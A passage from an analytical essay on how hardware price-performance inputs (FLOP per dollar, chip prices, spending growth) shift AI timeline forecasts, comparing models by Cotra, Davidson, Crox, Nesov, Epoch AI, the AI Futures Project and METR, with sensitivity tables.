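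The best-known public chart can easily mislead a reader who checks the forecasts against it. The version from Our World in Data (2026) still uses peak FP32 speeds and purchase prices, which give 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for an H100 bought for $26,000 and run for four years. That is less than a tenth of Cotra's 2022 figure and close to her 2020 one, which makes the revision look like a mistake. But it is close to the 2020 figure only because the low FP32 speed happens to offset the costs and losses that Cotra counted and the chart leaves out.

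## How much the choice matters in current forecasts

Changing only the hardware inputs moved the biological anchors forecast by as much as 15 years, because in that forecast spending and algorithms both reached their limits before the forecast date. Most current forecasts point to the next few years, when spending should still be growing quickly and algorithms improving quickly, so changing the hardware inputs usually moves the date by weeks or months.

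### Davidson's model and its 2025 update

Davidson's 2023 model starts from Cotra's framework and adds a feedback loop. It treats the economy as a set of tasks, more of which AI can do as effective compute rises. As AI helps design chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which raises effective compute further. Davidson estimated that AI would need a hundredfold increase in effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to all of them. He put the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the model reached that level in about 2040.

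John Crox re-estimated the model in 2025 and changed two inputs. The first was the growth rate of effective compute, which Crox raised from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. In the original settings, physical compute grew about 1.9-fold a year, because the share of world output spent on chips rose 19% a year, the share of chips used for training rose 55%, and output rose 3%. Algorithmic progress accounted for the rest. The new rate combines Epoch AI's estimates of at least 4-fold a year for physical compute and 3-fold for algorithms.

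The second was the compute required for full automation. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that the largest had effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP. On Davidson's curve, full automation then requires about 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of the original figure.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
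| Faster growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox also modeled three scenarios in a spreadsheet, with growth slowing in the central and conservative ones. The dates were 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027–28 in the central one and 2035 in the conservative one. His headline date of 2030 is the mean of the three. The aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen.

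The hardware growth rate has little effect on Crox's forecast. Crox assumed that chip efficiency grows 35% a year, the low end of a range that runs up to 60%, and noted that the 35% depends on which years the estimate covers. The forecast requires 200,000 times the effective compute of the 2024 systems, which takes 4.9 years at 12-fold annual growth. Using 60% for hardware shortens this by about four months, to 4.6 years. The guess about how much AI could already automate matters more. Crox considered 1% to 10% plausible, and the choice within that range changes the forecast by up to 1.9 years on Davidson's curve.

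### Where the early forecasts went wrong

Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's forecast came out so late. He found that she and Davidson had been close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. Cotra's 2.5-year halving time is equivalent to growth of 32% a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard has since shown 37% and then 49%. Both forecasters left out the lengthening of training runs. Their big mistake was algorithmic progress, which they expected to run at about 30% a year when the newer data show 200%. Total growth in effective compute was 10.7-fold a year, and they had expected 3.6-fold. (Confusingly, 3.6 is also the newer figure for physical compute alone, which multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms gives roughly the 10.7.)

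Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for a transformative model.

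That adjustment explains only part of the error, since even the unadjusted figure, a 16-month halving time, is 68% growth a year, far below 200%. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of target, because measured progress can differ tenfold between easy targets and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy target, with few large gains left to find.

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth numbers. With those numbers alone, Crox got late 2034, and he needed the lower requirement to get an earlier date. So Alexander's review is right about which growth rate was wrong, but it overstates how much correcting that rate changes the date.

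The review also revisits an objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption matters little. This is a good reply for a forecast centred on 2030, but not for the part of the distribution after 2040, which depends much more on hardware progress.

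### Sensitivity at today's growth rates

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a developer who needs 1,000 times today's level will wait ln(1,000) ÷ ln(10.7), or 2.91 years. The hardware part of that growth is 1.39-fold a year, an Epoch AI estimate used in *Slowdown After 2028*. Replacing it with the 1.49-fold on the current dashboard raises total growth to 11.5-fold a year and shortens the wait to 2.83 years, a difference of about one month.

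The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column shows the effect if today's FLOP per dollar turns out to be twice what the forecaster thought.

| What is growing | Effective compute, growth per year | Wait for 1,000-fold (years) | Date moves nearer if hardware grows 1.49-fold | Date moves nearer if the level is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as the early forecasts assumed | 3.6-fold | 5.4 | 3 months | 6 months |
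| Everything, newer data | 10.7-fold | 2.9 | 1 month | 4 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.8 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms that depend on it | 1.9-fold | 10.8 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Hardware only | 1.39-fold | 21.0 | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

Hardware accounts for only 14% of the growth in the second row (on a log scale) and all of it in the last, where nothing else improves. The same revision therefore shortens the wait 44 times as much in the last row, from 21 years to about 17.

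The fourth row follows Whitfill and colleagues in making algorithmic progress depend on the computation available for experiments. Their appendix cites an estimate for OpenAI that implies algorithms improve about 0.95 times as fast as research inputs grow. If computation is the only research input that matters, a freeze in spending also slows algorithmic progress, and most of the sensitivity to hardware prices returns.

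Large measurement errors still matter at today's pace of growth. Using an H100's FP32 speed from a chart for FP16 training understates FLOP per dollar 15-fold, which delays the forecast date by 14 months at 10.7-fold annual growth. If only hardware improves, the delay is more than eight years.

### When spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028*, by Vladimir Nesov, gives reasons to expect spending growth to stop fairly soon. He follows the largest training systems from about 24,000 A100s in 2022, through 100,000 H100s in 2024, to the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year, and its cost rises 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a 2028 system costs $140 billion, which Nesov thinks is borderline plausible, and a 2030 system costs $770 billion, which he thinks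 nobody will fund unless AI has already crossed important capability thresholds.

After that, he expects compute to grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take about 22 years. This is where the choice of price series becomes expensive:

| Hardware trend | Growth per year | Years for another 2,000-fold |
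|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, sales-weighted chips | 1.49-fold | 19 |
| Nesov | 1.4-fold | 23 |
| Cotra's 2.5-year halving time | 1.32-fold | 27 |

(Nesov rounds his figure down to 22.) The eight-year spread comes from three slopes that are practically indistinguishable in a forecast for 2029.

The weakest assumption is that spending stays flat. In the discussion below the essay, Nesov compared the largest projects of the dot-com boom with what big technology companies can afford now, and concluded that investment might grow about 1.1-fold a year over the long run. That growth would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward from about 2050 to 2045. The 1.1-fold figure is an average, since he expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery.

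Another objection from the same discussion points the other way. Chip designers fund research from sales, so if total spending on chips levelled off, their research budgets would too, and gains in hardware efficiency might fall to near zero. Nesov answered that price-performance had kept improving for decades even though nobody could predict what would sustain it. He offered 1.4-fold as an anchor without claiming confidence in it. The objection seems strong to the extent that the recent pace depended on unusually fast growth in chip revenue, and it makes the rows of the table optimistic as a group.

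AI progress may slow later than compute growth does. One commenter guessed that a slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use larger training runs and would get better at using the compute and staff they already had.

Whitfill and colleagues show how a slowdown might affect AI abilities. In their model, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows in proportion to total research compute. They tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times as much compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers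 only two families and the levelling off may be a sign of diminishing returns.

For OpenAI, task length and compute have grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. If that continued after spending stopped growing, task length would double only as fast as FLOP per dollar, which takes 25 months at 1.39-fold annual growth and 21 months at 1.49-fold. Going from one-day to one-month tasks, roughly a twentyfold increase, would take 9.1 years at the slower rate and 7.5 years at the faster one.

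If returns to compute diminish, the forecast delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. These results assume that AI does not start speeding up its own development without extra compute, and that assumption looks much less safe now than it did in 2025.

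### Forecasts with a price in them

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, the Direct Approach, uses price-performance as an explicit input. It uses scaling laws to estimate the compute requirement, defined as the size of training run needed before a judge could not reliably tell the trained model's scientific writing from an expert's. The median date for transformative AI was 2029. A tenth of simulations reached it by 2025, and a tenth had not reached it by 2084.

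The hardware term starts from the trend in the speed of top GPUs and adds gains from specialisation, such as shorter number formats, up to a limit of 250-fold. It then divides by a fixed price of $5,000 per chip. That price was already low in 2023, when an H100 cost about $30,000, but the H100 was also far faster than the chip in the model. At one-third utilisation over three years, an H100 bought for $30,000 gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 2.6 times the model's figure for 2023. By the level rule, correcting this would bring the date five months closer at 10.7-fold growth.

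Holding the price fixed also makes the price-performance slope too steep, because chip prices rise. If they rise 15% a year, as the release prices of NVIDIA's datacenter chips have, correcting the slope delays closing a 1,000-fold gap by about two months.

The effect should be much larger in the late part of the distribution. The model caps spending on a single run at somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. In simulations with a low cap, further growth soon has to come from hardware and algorithms, and algorithmic progress is also limited. The dates in the 2080s probably come largely from these simulations.

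Anyone who rebuilds the model should check its published formulas against the text. One formula sets the specialisation gain to the *larger* of the projected gain and the 250-fold limit, which gives every chip the full 250-fold gain on the first day. Another uses the ratio of one year's chip speed to the previous year's where the text calls for the growth rate, so a chip's working life comes out at about ten months instead of three years. The text is clear about what the model should do, so these look like errors in the write-up.

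GATE, a later Epoch AI model, adds the economics of investment and automation. Its simulated investors decide how much to spend on compute, so cheaper chips can change both the amount they spend and how much compute it buys. Under the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

### Forecasts without one

Other recent forecasts take compute as given and focus on capabilities. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. That version used the trend in task length measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, to estimate the effective compute at which AI could replace a company's programmers. The leading company's compute comes from a projected series, so any assumption about chip prices is built into that series and is not a separate parameter.

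The assumption can still matter. When the group built this model, it projected slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff than it had for AI 2027, which delayed the median date for superhuman coding by about a year. Nobody updated the series between December 2025 and the August 2026 revision, and Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, said he had come to expect more AI investment since December. If the leading company has 1.5 times the compute projected in the series, the level rule would put the date about two months too late.

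The August revision added two ways to estimate the requirement, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the second doesn't use compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI was making programmers 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and bring full automation in about May 2028.

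METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. It assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. A forecaster could use a price series to estimate compute growth, but the series would affect the result only by changing total compute growth.

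Evidence about capabilities has changed these forecasts much more than any chip price could. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

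Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, and their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

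If current forecasts are even roughly right, hardware prices have almost no effect on when a milestone arrives. For a milestone one year away at 10.7-fold annual growth, raising the hardware price-performance factor in that growth from 1.39 to 1.49 brings the date forward by about ten days.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* proposed leaving prices out and using physical quantities:

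**training FLOP = speed per mm² of chip × mm² of chip made worldwide × share used in the run × length of the run**

The commenter expected that in the three years after 2025, speed per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the largest run's share 1.5-fold. Together these give growth of about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. Once the share stops rising, the commenter expected speed to grow 1.2-fold a year and production 1.3-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22.

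This approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on NVIDIA's margin, the rental market or inflation, all of which can change the price of compute while the chips stay the same. It also makes physical limits easier to see. The commenter estimated that AI was using only 5–10% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the company that makes most AI chips. If that capacity stayed fixed and AI's use of it grew 1.65-fold a year, AI would need all of it within about five or six years.

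But forecasting a developer's share of the world's chip area means guessing price and budget together, because the share is the developer's spending divided by the price per mm² and by the total area made. Nesov made a similar point when he called one company's share of the chip market "a ratio of two unrelated numbers". He also argued that wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, are getting more complicated to make, so a fixed budget won't necessarily buy more when output rises.

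The physical method also keeps most of the other measurement problems. Speed per mm² still depends on the number format, and the result still needs a utilisation rate. Chip area also leaves out memory, and a memory shortage raised the price of AI servers in 2026. The method is a useful check on price-based forecasts, especially for the late 2020s, when factories may be the limit. It works best for estimating the whole world's computing capacity, because that doesn't require estimating one company's share. For a single company with a known budget, price is still more direct.

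### The first system and the millionth copy

A developer trains a system once but pays for every copy it runs, so there is a good argument that price-performance matters more for how many AI systems can work than for when the first one exists. Take an AI worker that keeps one H100 busy all year:

| Price of the H100 | Cost per hour | Cost per worker per year | Workers for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
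| Full cost of ownership | $1.74 | $15,000 | 66,000 |
| Hourly cloud rent, September 2026 | $3.28 | $29,000 | 35,000 |
| Google Cloud's listed rent | $11.06 | $97,000 | 10,000 |

A given budget buys less than a sixth as many workers under the most expensive option as under the cheapest. With 10.7-fold annual growth, the same price difference in a training run moves the date of the first system by about nine months. The price difference could also determine whether the workers are worth employing, since many jobs pay more than $15,000 a year but fewer pay more than $97,000.

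Dollars per unit of output is the right price for estimating how many AI workers a company can run, because memory limits how fast chips generate text. An estimate based on peak FLOP per dollar would therefore be too low for a Chinese company using H20s.

Right after training, though, the price of hardware hardly matters. A developer that has just finished a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days owns or rents chips that do about 1.2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second. If one copy of the model needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips can immediately run over a million copies. After that, the cost of hardware determines how fast the number of copies can grow.

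The argument also gets weaker when the copies are doing AI research. In Davidson's model, cheaper compute means more research by AI, which brings the next system sooner, so the price of running copies affects the timeline. AI may also lower that price by helping to design and make chips. The AI Futures Model leaves out this effect, and Halstead thinks that if it were included, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to go from automating programming to matching the top experts in nearly every field.
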